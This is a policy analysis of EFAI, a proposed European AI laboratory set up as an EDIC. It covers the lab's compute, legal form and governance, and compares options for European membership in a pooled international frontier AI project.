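EFAI would get a lot of compute by the standards of European public research. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for Europe, was the first AI project to get strategic access to several EuroHPC centres at once. Its grant was just over 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). EFAI would get about ten times as much every year.

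EFAI is small compared with the planned gigafactories. The Union originally planned for each gigafactory to have around 100,000 advanced chips, according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. EFAI would have roughly a ninth of that. It would also have less than half as many as the largest AI factories, which have about 25,000 processors according to a presentation by Cordova Morey. A 100,000-chip site could deliver EFAI's entire five-year allocation in just under seven months.

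If every chip were an H100 running at the rate assumed for JUPITER, EFAI could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. That would be enough for many medium-sized experiments, but even its total over five years, 7.2 × 10^26 operations, would be below Forethought's threshold of 10^27 for a single training run.

The real figure could be much lower, because a GPU hour on an old chip counts the same as one on a new chip. Axner (2026) listed 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's machines in January, including Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, and AMD's MI250X. An A100 does roughly a third as much training work as an H100. If all of EFAI's hours were on A100s, they would equal fewer than 4,000 H100s running all year.

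The computing hours may also be spread over several countries. Large training runs work best on thousands of identical chips in one building, with fast connections between them. If EFAI got 2,000 chips in Finland, 3,000 in Germany and 2,000 in Italy, its researchers could run separate experiments on each supercomputer, but they would struggle to train one large model across all three. They might also have to adapt their software, because Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips while JUPITER in Germany and Leonardo in Italy use Nvidia's.

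### Where the hours would come from

The governments haven't yet fixed what each of them will contribute, Paperjam reports. Suppose they divided the hours by population:

- Germany would owe about 31 million hours a year, or 3,500 chips, which is less than a third of its half of JUPITER.
- France would owe about 25 million, or 2,900 chips, nearly twice the number of H100s in Jean Zay.
- The Netherlands would owe between 6 and 7 million, or about 750 chips, more than the few hundred H100s in Snellius.
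- Luxembourg would owe about 250,000, or fewer than 30 chips.

To keep this promise, France and the Netherlands would therefore need to use older chips or new machines, such as Alice Recoque and the planned Dutch AI factory. Germany could provide nearly all 100 million hours alone, but only by committing almost all of its half of JUPITER, which German scientists already use for climate models, physics and much else.

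The obvious source of more computing power is the Union's own share of the EuroHPC machines, which the seven governments can't allocate. The Commission has promised to speed up approvals for the EDIC and, according to the Élysée, for some matching resources, presumably computing time. If the Union matched the countries hour for hour, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 22,800 chips.

EuroHPC's governing board would probably have to agree to that. If the board used the voting rule for the Union's gigafactory time and all 27 member states took part, EFAI's seven founders would need the support of the Commission and at least eight countries outside the initiative.

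### How governments set up an EDIC

The Union created the EDIC in Decision 2022/2481, which sets its digital targets for 2030. EU countries had often wanted to run digital projects together but had no convenient legal body for doing so. They had to negotiate a treaty, set up a company in one country or ask the Union to create an agency. An EDIC gives them a ready-made form, in five steps:

1. At least three member states agree on a joint project and on what each will contribute, in money or in kind.
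2. They write statutes that cover the seat, voting rights, contributions, liability and ownership of any results.
3. They apply to the Commission. The host country adds a declaration about the consortium's tax status.
4. The Commission checks the application and drafts a decision, which a committee of officials from all 27 member states examines.
5. The EDIC becomes a legal person on the day the Commission's decision takes effect.

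With seven founders, EFAI meets the minimum of three countries. The committee is also unlikely to stop it, because a formal rejection takes the same qualified majority as in the Council, which must include countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The founders have about 60%, so the other 20 countries could not reach that threshold on their own. However, if at least 14 countries opposed the draft, the Commission might have to amend it or take it to an appeal committee.

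If the Commission rejected EFAI, the governments could still form a consortium by ordinary agreement. They couldn't call it an EDIC, and they would need another legal basis, such as a foundation under French or German law. The Commission can therefore delay the project and influence its statutes, but it can't stop the seven governments from funding a laboratory together.

### Who would be in charge

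An EDIC's members make its main decisions in an assembly, which adopts the budget and appoints a director. The director runs the organisation and represents it legally.

Only member states that contribute something get a vote. Decision 2022/2481 doesn't prescribe how to divide the votes, so EFAI's founders could give each country one vote or link votes to contributions. Under the first rule, each of the seven would have 14% of the votes. If votes were proportional to contributions, Germany would have 31% and Luxembourg about a quarter of 1%, based on the population-based split above.

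Companies can become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together keep a majority of the votes, however much others pay. EFAI's private partners have pledged most of the money announced so far. Under this rule, Schwarz Digits and AMD could have seats in the assembly, but they couldn't outvote the governments if the governments voted together.

The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions but has no vote. If a programme it manages directly, such as Digital Europe, helps fund the project, the Commission can veto decisions about the activities that the programme funds. The more of EFAI's work the Union paid for, the more of its decisions the Commission could therefore block. The Commission can also dissolve an EDIC that seriously breaches the rules and fails to correct the problem.

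Countries outside the EU can also take part if the statutes provide for it. The wider rules on these joint projects refer to countries associated with the Union's digital programmes, so Norway would be an easier case than the United States. Even if the United States could join, it would have to accept a permanent European majority in the assembly. The US government would be unlikely to put the country's best models under such an organisation, but it might let an American laboratory work with EFAI under a contract.

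An EDIC must also publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days. That suits a lab devoted to open science. If the lab took part in a secretive frontier project, the assembly would have to word its decisions carefully or leave sensitive matters to the director.

### What ALT-EDIC does with the same legal form

ALT-EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies, was one of the first two EDICs. The Commission set it up in February 2024, 13 months after the rules took effect. Its seat is in Villers-Cotterêts, north-east of Paris. More than a dozen member states belong to it, compared with seven countries in EFAI.

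ALT-EDIC's members worried that AI would work well in English and badly in languages such as Latvian or Greek. The consortium collects language data and helps European organisations build and adapt models. It also coordinates LLMs4EU, a large project with money from the Digital Europe Programme. This shows that an EDIC can sign a substantial grant agreement in its own name and manage work by many partners. ALT-EDIC depends on others for compute, and Cordova Morey lists support for it among the tasks of the AI factories.

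EFAI would use the same legal form as ALT-EDIC to run its own laboratory, which is much more demanding. ALT-EDIC mostly coordinates work that companies and universities do themselves, and if one of them is late, the others can usually carry on. EFAI's laboratory would have to pay hundreds of staff every month and would need a large, predictable supply of chips. ALT-EDIC's experience suggests that the legal side of EFAI should work, but it offers much less evidence that seven governments will keep delivering computing time for five years when their own researchers also want it.

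EFAI also has to move faster. Telecompaper expects it to start operations in the second quarter of 2027, at most seven months after the launch. The Commission has more experience with EDICs than it had in 2023 and has promised to act quickly. If the EDIC isn't ready in time, the private partners could pay the first researchers through an ordinary foundation.

### Could EFAI sign for its members?

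Once the EDIC exists, it could sign a contract with a pooled project. EU law gives an EDIC the fullest legal capacity that each member state grants to legal persons, so it can buy equipment, own patents, employ people and go to court. EFAI could sell or donate computing hours it controls, lend researchers who agree to go, or license a model it has trained.

EFAI couldn't make a treaty for the seven governments, because it would be neither a state nor an international organisation with treaty-making power. The EDIC rules give a consortium legal capacity under national law, but that capacity doesn't create obligations between Germany and Japan. In an EDIC's application, the host country recognises it as an international body, but only for VAT and excise duties. Each of the seven governments could authorise EFAI's director to sign a treaty on its behalf, but the seven states would then be the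 parties, and each would follow its usual ratification procedures.

The difference would matter if a member stopped providing what it had promised. Suppose EFAI signed a contract to give a project in Canada 20 million GPU hours a year, and after two years a new Finnish government stopped providing Finland's share. The project could sue EFAI for the missing hours. It generally couldn't sue Finland, because an EDIC's members are liable for its debts only up to what they have contributed, unless the statutes say otherwise. The Union isn't liable for those debts. Under a treaty, Finland itself would have made the promise to the other parties.

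EFAI would have a similar role to Fusion for Energy, which delivers Europe's parts for ITER while Euratom remains responsible to the other parties. But EFAI has no equivalent of Euratom, so if the seven governments wanted to bring it into a pooled project, they or the Union would have to sign the main agreement and accept responsibility for what EFAI delivered.

EFAI's contracts also couldn't override limits on how it may use its resources. If Germany gave it time on JUPITER for research in Europe, EFAI would need Germany's permission to pass that time on to a project with American members.

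### What exists in December 2026

| Contribution | What the founders have announced | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private money | €800 million over five years | The partners have to pay it |
| National compute | 100 million GPU hours a year | Each government has to fix and deliver its share |
| Union support | Faster approvals and matching resources | The responsible bodies have to approve them |
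| Legal body | An EDIC | The Commission has to set it up |
| Staff and models | A world-class laboratory | EFAI has to hire researchers, who then have to build something |

So far EFAI consists of promises, which is normal for a project launched three days ago. The private pledge is the most specific. The compute plan includes a number, but the countries have not agreed how to divide it, and a future finance minister or supercomputing centre could easily deliver less than the seven leaders intended.

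Still, it matters that national governments started the initiative. They didn't wait for the Union's next long-term budget or for all 27 countries to agree, and they found private partners before they had a legal body. A group of governments can evidently agree on a joint AI project faster than the Union could write one into its research programme. But these governments chose a form of organisation that the Commission must approve, and they may need the Union's computing time to make the lab as large as they want.

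The group also leaves out most of the Union's members. Its seven countries produce about two thirds of the EU's economic output and include both of the EU founders on Forethought's list, Germany and the Netherlands. The 20 absent countries include Spain, whose MareNostrum 5 supplied part of OpenEuroLLM's grant, and Sweden, where Mistral is investing in a data centre that is not yet open. These 20 countries can later join the EDIC on fair and reasonable terms. They can also become non-voting observers without contributing anything.

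EFAI's members can't claim to speak for countries that haven't joined. If the EU provides matching compute, those countries will help pay for it through the EU budget without having a vote in EFAI's assembly. A Spanish minister could reasonably ask why Spain should support that arrangement in EuroHPC, and the simplest answer would be to offer Spain a seat.

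## Which form of European membership would hold up?

EFAI's founders haven't said who would sign if a project outside Europe invited them to join. Several published proposals would give Europe a seat, but many of them describe a European-run laboratory that outsiders could join. Only some of their ideas apply to a European share in a project run from Washington or Ottawa.

### A joint undertaking with outside members

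CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, has published the most detailed plan. It would create a "CERN for AI" as a joint undertaking under Article 187, the legal form EuroHPC has. *CERN for AI*, an earlier CFG report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, put the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is €10–12 billion a year, nearly as much as the Union spends annually on all of Horizon Europe. The Union, member countries and companies would pay most of the cost up front, and the institution would later earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

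A board of political representatives from the member countries would decide strategy, while the institution's managers ran its daily work. Companies could advise but not govern. CFG proposes admitting the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founders alongside countries in the EU and the European Economic Area. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and work only on less sensitive projects. CFG also wants rules, which the ITER agreement lacks, for suspending or expelling a member that leaks technology.

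CFG prefers Article 187 partly because it is quick, and says EuroHPC was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. That understates how long the setup took, since the Commission ran EuroHPC until September 2020, almost two years after the Council created it. CFG also notes that EuroHPC struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff in 2023.

The board may be a bigger obstacle. In EuroHPC the Commission holds half the votes, but CFG would fill the board with national representatives and leave out EU officials. Only the Commission can propose a joint undertaking, and it seems unlikely to propose paying billions of euros into a body that gave it no vote.

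### A treaty among governments

Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries to set up the institution by treaty. Like CERN, it would be independent of industry, individual governments and the Commission. Each country would send one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. The treaty would guarantee public funding for decades, and researchers from all over Europe would work at one site before taking what they learned home.

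Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of misusing CERN's name. President von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since applied the comparison to its gigafactories and to a bundle of research grants. Hoos and Irgens see nothing of the CERN model in either. Tremolada reported in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that scientists who met in Bologna, including the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi, made a similar appeal for a public and independent European research centre.

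An institution that took only public money would be more independent, but it would have to turn away companies like Schwarz Digits and AMD, which have pledged most of the money announced for EFAI. CFG rejects the treaty route because it expects ratification to take too long, but CERN's history suggests that work can begin before a treaty is ratified. Governments set up a provisional council in 1952, which chose the site near Geneva and began planning the accelerators. They signed the CERN convention in July 1953, and it came into force 15 months later.

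### Seats in an American-led project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses the F-35 fighter jet programme as a model for a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Countries joined the programme in three tiers, based on how much they paid. A higher tier brought more technology, better chances of winning contracts and earlier access to the aircraft. The United Kingdom was the only partner in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands joined the second, and Denmark and Norway the third. An AI project on this model would probably also give European countries unequal places. It could expel them too, as the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 after Turkey bought Russian air defence missiles.

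The same paper ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility. It also describes how the allies, if Washington refused to include them, could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Threatening to do so would give them some leverage over Washington, but Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and might not go through with it.

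The think tank Forethought models its proposal for an international AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation formed in 1964. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States started with 60.1% of the voting shares, and European countries signed separately. In its series on international AGI projects, Forethought proposes that other countries influence a small number of important decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

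European governments negotiated jointly over Intelsat, however. In 1963 they formed a conference on satellite communications to agree on a common position before they dealt with the Americans. Together they received about 30% of the shares, which gave them more influence than any one of them could have had alone. European states could likewise negotiate jointly over an AI project but join it individually.

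### One name for incompatible projects

People who support a "CERN for AI" may want opposite things. Brundage would bring the leading companies' frontier work into one secure project. Hoos and Irgens want a European centre that reduces dependence on those companies, and the Commission has used the CERN comparison for computing sites that the companies could rent. In a 2023 study written for a course on AI governance, Wright found it unclear whether the purpose of proposals for a CERN for AI was to make AI safer or more powerful.

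The disagreement affects who should represent Europe. If the aim is open research, a government can pay its fee and send scientists, as it does at CERN, and a leak matters little. A project that merges the best American and European models would have to restrict access, vet staff and probably exclude some EU countries. European leaders could all endorse a CERN for AI without realising that some of them meant to compete with American laboratories and others to join them.

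The Commission's current plans start within the EU. According to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission and EuroHPC launched a competition in February to fund one project that will train a frontier model. The Commission is also preparing a Frontier AI Initiative, which is separate from EFAI, and has consulted a Commission expert forum that includes member states' representatives. The Centre for Future Generations argues that British, Canadian and Swiss partners could contribute money, talent and infrastructure to the Frontier AI Initiative.

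### Would Europe do better to buy access?

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan by a group of economists, computer scientists and former politicians, focuses on securing access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would cost so much. Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports the group's estimate of that cost as roughly €800 billion for the first three years, about 25 times CFG's budget. The group thinks a half-hearted attempt to catch up is probably the worst option.

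The strategy suggests that European countries offer foreign AI companies land, grid connections and fast permits for data centres in return for guaranteeing Europeans the same access to their models as customers at home. A company that broke the agreement could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the strategy also calls for an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML's machines. This alliance would bargain much as a group of governments would over a pooled project.

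The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks similar proposals in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that integration with American frontier labs would lead to further capture. A pooled project would answer part of this objection if European members held votes and part of the key to its models. If they only hosted data centres and received a discount, they would still be customers, with the added expense of powering the data centres.

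### Five forms of membership

European membership in an outside project could take five forms. The Union could sign alone, sign a mixed agreement with some or all of its member states, or sign and hand the work to a joint undertaking. A group of governments could instead appoint one agent to negotiate and collect contributions, or each government could join separately.

| | Union alone | Mixed agreement | Joint undertaking delivers | Group with one agent | Separate members |
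|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Research and model safety | Every chapter | The Union must sign for it | Research and security | Research and security |
| Money | Little before 2028 | National and Union money | Union, national and private money | National and private money | National money |
| Compute | The Union's share | Union and national shares | Union share, plus what states add | The group's national shares | Each country's own share |
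| Weights and staff | By contract | By contract | By contract, or with the lab as a member | By contract | By contract |
| Inspection | Across the EU, with a new law | Across the EU, with a new law | Its own sites; the Commission elsewhere | Sites and labs that take part | Sites and labs that take part |
| Speed | Slow | Slowest if all 27 ratify | Slow to set up | Fast | Fastest for one country |
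| Secrecy | Hard with 27 governments | Depends on who joins | Possible with tiers | Good in a small group | Best between close allies |
| Smaller states | All have a say | All can ask to join | All can join, but money may decide votes | Members only | Most stay outside |
| United Kingdom | Separate party | Separate party | Member through EU programmes | Full member of the group | Separate party |

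No form of membership gives Europe a laboratory to contribute, because the company and its researchers have to agree in every case. The forms differ in money, compute, inspection and the treatment of countries that can't pay much.

If the Union joined alone, it would own little of what the project wants. Its negotiators could meet this objection by promising only what the Union controls, namely a fixed sum, some computing time and enforcement of common rules. Other members would then have one partner whose promises bind all 27 countries and survive national elections. Small states such as Estonia and Malta would have a say through the Council that they would probably never get on the project's own board.

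A mixed agreement can cover everything, but each member state that joins must ratify it, so it would work best with only five or six governments alongside the Union. It also avoids court disputes over whether a government has promised something that only the Union may promise.

The Union would have to pass a law and sign an agreement before a joint undertaking could deliver anything. The extra work might be worthwhile in a project that lasted ten years, because a permanent organisation can order chips, check invoices and chase late payments better than a committee of ministers. Fusion for Energy has done this kind of work for ITER through several changes of government, although it couldn't keep the costs down. Companies could also pay into a joint undertaking directly.

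A group of governments with one agent would leave out most of the Union, and the outsiders could fairly complain that the group was using Europe's name. The group could best answer this by letting any member state join later on the founders' terms and contribute in proportion to its economy. If seven countries needed €5 billion and Estonia then joined, its share would be about €16 million. The governments could also argue that waiting for all 27 might leave Europe without a seat. Their agent would need firm instructions, because a negotiator who had to consult seven governments about every clause would save little time.

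With separate membership, each government would answer to its own parliament for its own money, and one country's withdrawal wouldn't increase the others' bills. But a large partner could easily play European governments off against each other. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum terms beforehand, as they did with Intelsat, though this wouldn't help countries that aren't invited to join.

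The need for secrecy counts against the larger forms, but less than one might expect, because the Union already has agreements on exchanging classified information with the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It could also keep most technical details inside the project and give the Council only what ministers need to make decisions. But it would still have to consult 27 governments about sensitive matters, and each additional ministry makes a leak more likely. A joint undertaking could restrict the best models to full members, as CFG proposes, but it would be subject to EU rules on public access to documents, which have exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

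### Where the United Kingdom fits

The United Kingdom could strengthen a European bid, but it may not need one. Forethought already lists it among the nine founders of its project, and it has a much closer intelligence relationship with the United States than the Union does. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, which gives Britain as much reason to work with Canada and Japan as with its European neighbours.

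British policy advice this autumn has favoured broad coalitions. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) says the UK should help middle powers to cooperate. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants the UK to use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, with the United States and China taking part. A government that followed this advice might hesitate to join a European bloc first.

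The United Kingdom could contribute less than DeepMind's presence in London suggests, because Google would decide whether to share the lab's models. Britain's investment screening law covers buying or licensing technology as well as buying companies, so the government could probably block a transfer of DeepMind's weights that threatened national security, but it couldn't use the law to order one. The government itself could offer its AI Security Institute's experience in testing models and time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips.

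Each form would treat the United Kingdom's contribution differently. If the Union signed alone or in a mixed agreement, the United Kingdom would be a separate party and could vote against the Union. A joint undertaking could admit the United Kingdom as a member because it is associated with Horizon Europe, but the two sides would have to agree on how much it would pay. In November 2025, talks on British participation in the Union's €150 billion defence loan scheme broke down over the entry fee.

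A group of governments could admit the United Kingdom on equal terms from the start if it used an ordinary treaty. If it used an EDIC, EU member states would have to keep the majority of votes. That might be acceptable for a research lab, but the British government would have little reason to place its seat in a frontier project under an organisation it could never lead.

### Six months to deliver

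Suppose a project based in Canada, with American and Japanese members, makes Europe an offer on 1 January 2027. Europe can be a founder if it delivers four things by 30 June:

- €5 billion in cash;
- 50,000 H100-equivalent chips for a year, in addition to the cash;
- Mistral's best model and some of its researchers;
- access for the project's inspectors to every site and laboratory that contributes.

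The treaty is already drafted, and Europe can choose who signs. Three candidates are the strongest because each can combine resources from several countries: EFAI's seven governments with a joint agent, the Union with a joint undertaking, and a mixed agreement between the Union and the seven. The table shows who would have to agree in each case.

| | Seven governments, one agent | Union with a joint undertaking | Union and the seven together |
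|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Seven governments and their parliaments | Council and European Parliament | All of these |
| €5 billion | Seven national parliaments | Council and European Parliament, plus any states that add money | Both levels, after they agree on a split |
| 50,000 chips | Each government, plus private owners | EuroHPC's board, plus states and private owners | All of these |
| Model and researchers | Mistral and each researcher | Mistral and each researcher | Mistral and each researcher |
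| Inspectors | Site owners and Mistral | Site owners and Mistral, with the Commission | Site owners and Mistral, with the Commission |

#### The seven governments

The seven could appoint an agent in January, perhaps the Dutch government, with a spending limit and a list of conditions. EFAI couldn't do the job because it might not legally exist until the spring. If they split the €5 billion by economic size, Germany would owe about €1.8 billion, France €1.2 billion and Luxembourg less than €40 million.

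The funding is most likely to stall in France. The country's deficit already exceeds the EU limit, and it elects a new president in the spring. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted EFAI's launch, can't stand again, and a new government might want to reconsider the project just as the payment fell due. Germany could advance part of the French share, but the Bundestag would want to know how France would repay the money.

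Chips would be harder to find. Germany's half of JUPITER, together with the newest chips in France's Jean Zay and the Dutch Snellius, comes to about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Even if scientists in all three countries gave up their time on these machines for a year, the group would have to rent another 36,000. Renting them for the year would cost about €630 million, assuming €2 per chip-hour. Mistral's planned French site could hold roughly that many, but it may not open in time, and other customers have already reserved much of the company's future capacity, so the agent would probably have to rent from American cloud companies with data centres in Europe.

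Mistral would have a strong negotiating position, since the deadline would be public and no other EU company has a comparable model. France could buy a licence for a copy of the weights and offer researchers funded posts. Inspectors could enter Mistral's offices under the licence contract, but they would need separate approval from the Commission and Germany to inspect JUPITER.

By June the seven might have most of the money, a licence for Mistral's model, some researchers and a rental contract for the missing chips. They could sign the treaty on time and follow it as far as existing law allowed while their parliaments ratified it, as governments did with the space station. The Dutch parliament can approve a treaty tacitly if neither chamber asks for a debate within 30 days, but other parliaments would take longer. If the United Kingdom joined, its share of the cash would be about €1.1 billion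 and Germany's would fall to €1.4 billion. Isambard-AI would reduce the number of chips to rent, but only to about 31,000.

#### The Union with a joint undertaking

The Commission could save time by changing EuroHPC's rules instead of creating a new joint undertaking. The Council took about six months to add gigafactories to those rules after the Commission proposed the change in July 2025. A similar amendment might therefore pass just before the June deadline, leaving no time to use it.

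The Union would also need a negotiating mandate. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Council of the EU approved one three months after the Commission asked. If approval took as long this time, the remaining time until the end of June would be left for negotiation and signature, assuming no government disputed the Commission's role. The Parliament's consent would almost certainly come later.

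Finding €5 billion would be even harder. The sum is more than a third of what Horizon Europe spends in an average year, and the Union has already agreed on its budget for 2027. The Council and the Parliament would have to amend it and take money from other programmes. They might find a first instalment of a few hundred million euros, with national governments adding the rest.

EuroHPC couldn't supply the chips from its own machines. Even JUPITER has fewer than half the H100-equivalents planned for the project, many of the GPUs in the other machines are older than the H100, and national institutions control part of the computing time. The Union would have to rent chips too, under EU procurement rules. Its strongest contribution would be inspection, since the AI Office already has experts and legal powers over model developers, but the project could inspect very little until the other contributions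 arrived.

#### The Union and the seven together

A mixed agreement would let the governments provide the cash, chips and licence while the Commission handled rules and inspection. Of the three arrangements, only this one could cover the project's long-term demands, including future limits on training by companies that don't take part. It would also be the easiest to delay. The Council would have to decide which parts the Commission negotiated, and the 20 countries outside the group would vote on an agreement that gave the other seven their own seats.

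Spain could reasonably ask for a place in return for its support. Poland might insist that the Commission leave security matters to the governments, and the Commission might argue that access to model weights is part of model safety. These would be ordinary disputes, but settling even two could take most of the six months.

The seven could meet the deadline by signing first, with a clause that let the Union join later. The Commission would need to agree that their promises on inspection didn't interfere with the AI Act, and the Canadians, Americans and Japanese would want to know how many votes Europe would have once the Union joined. If the seven settled both points before June, the Union could take over the inspection rules once it had a mandate, and a joint undertaking could start paying part of the bill in 2028.
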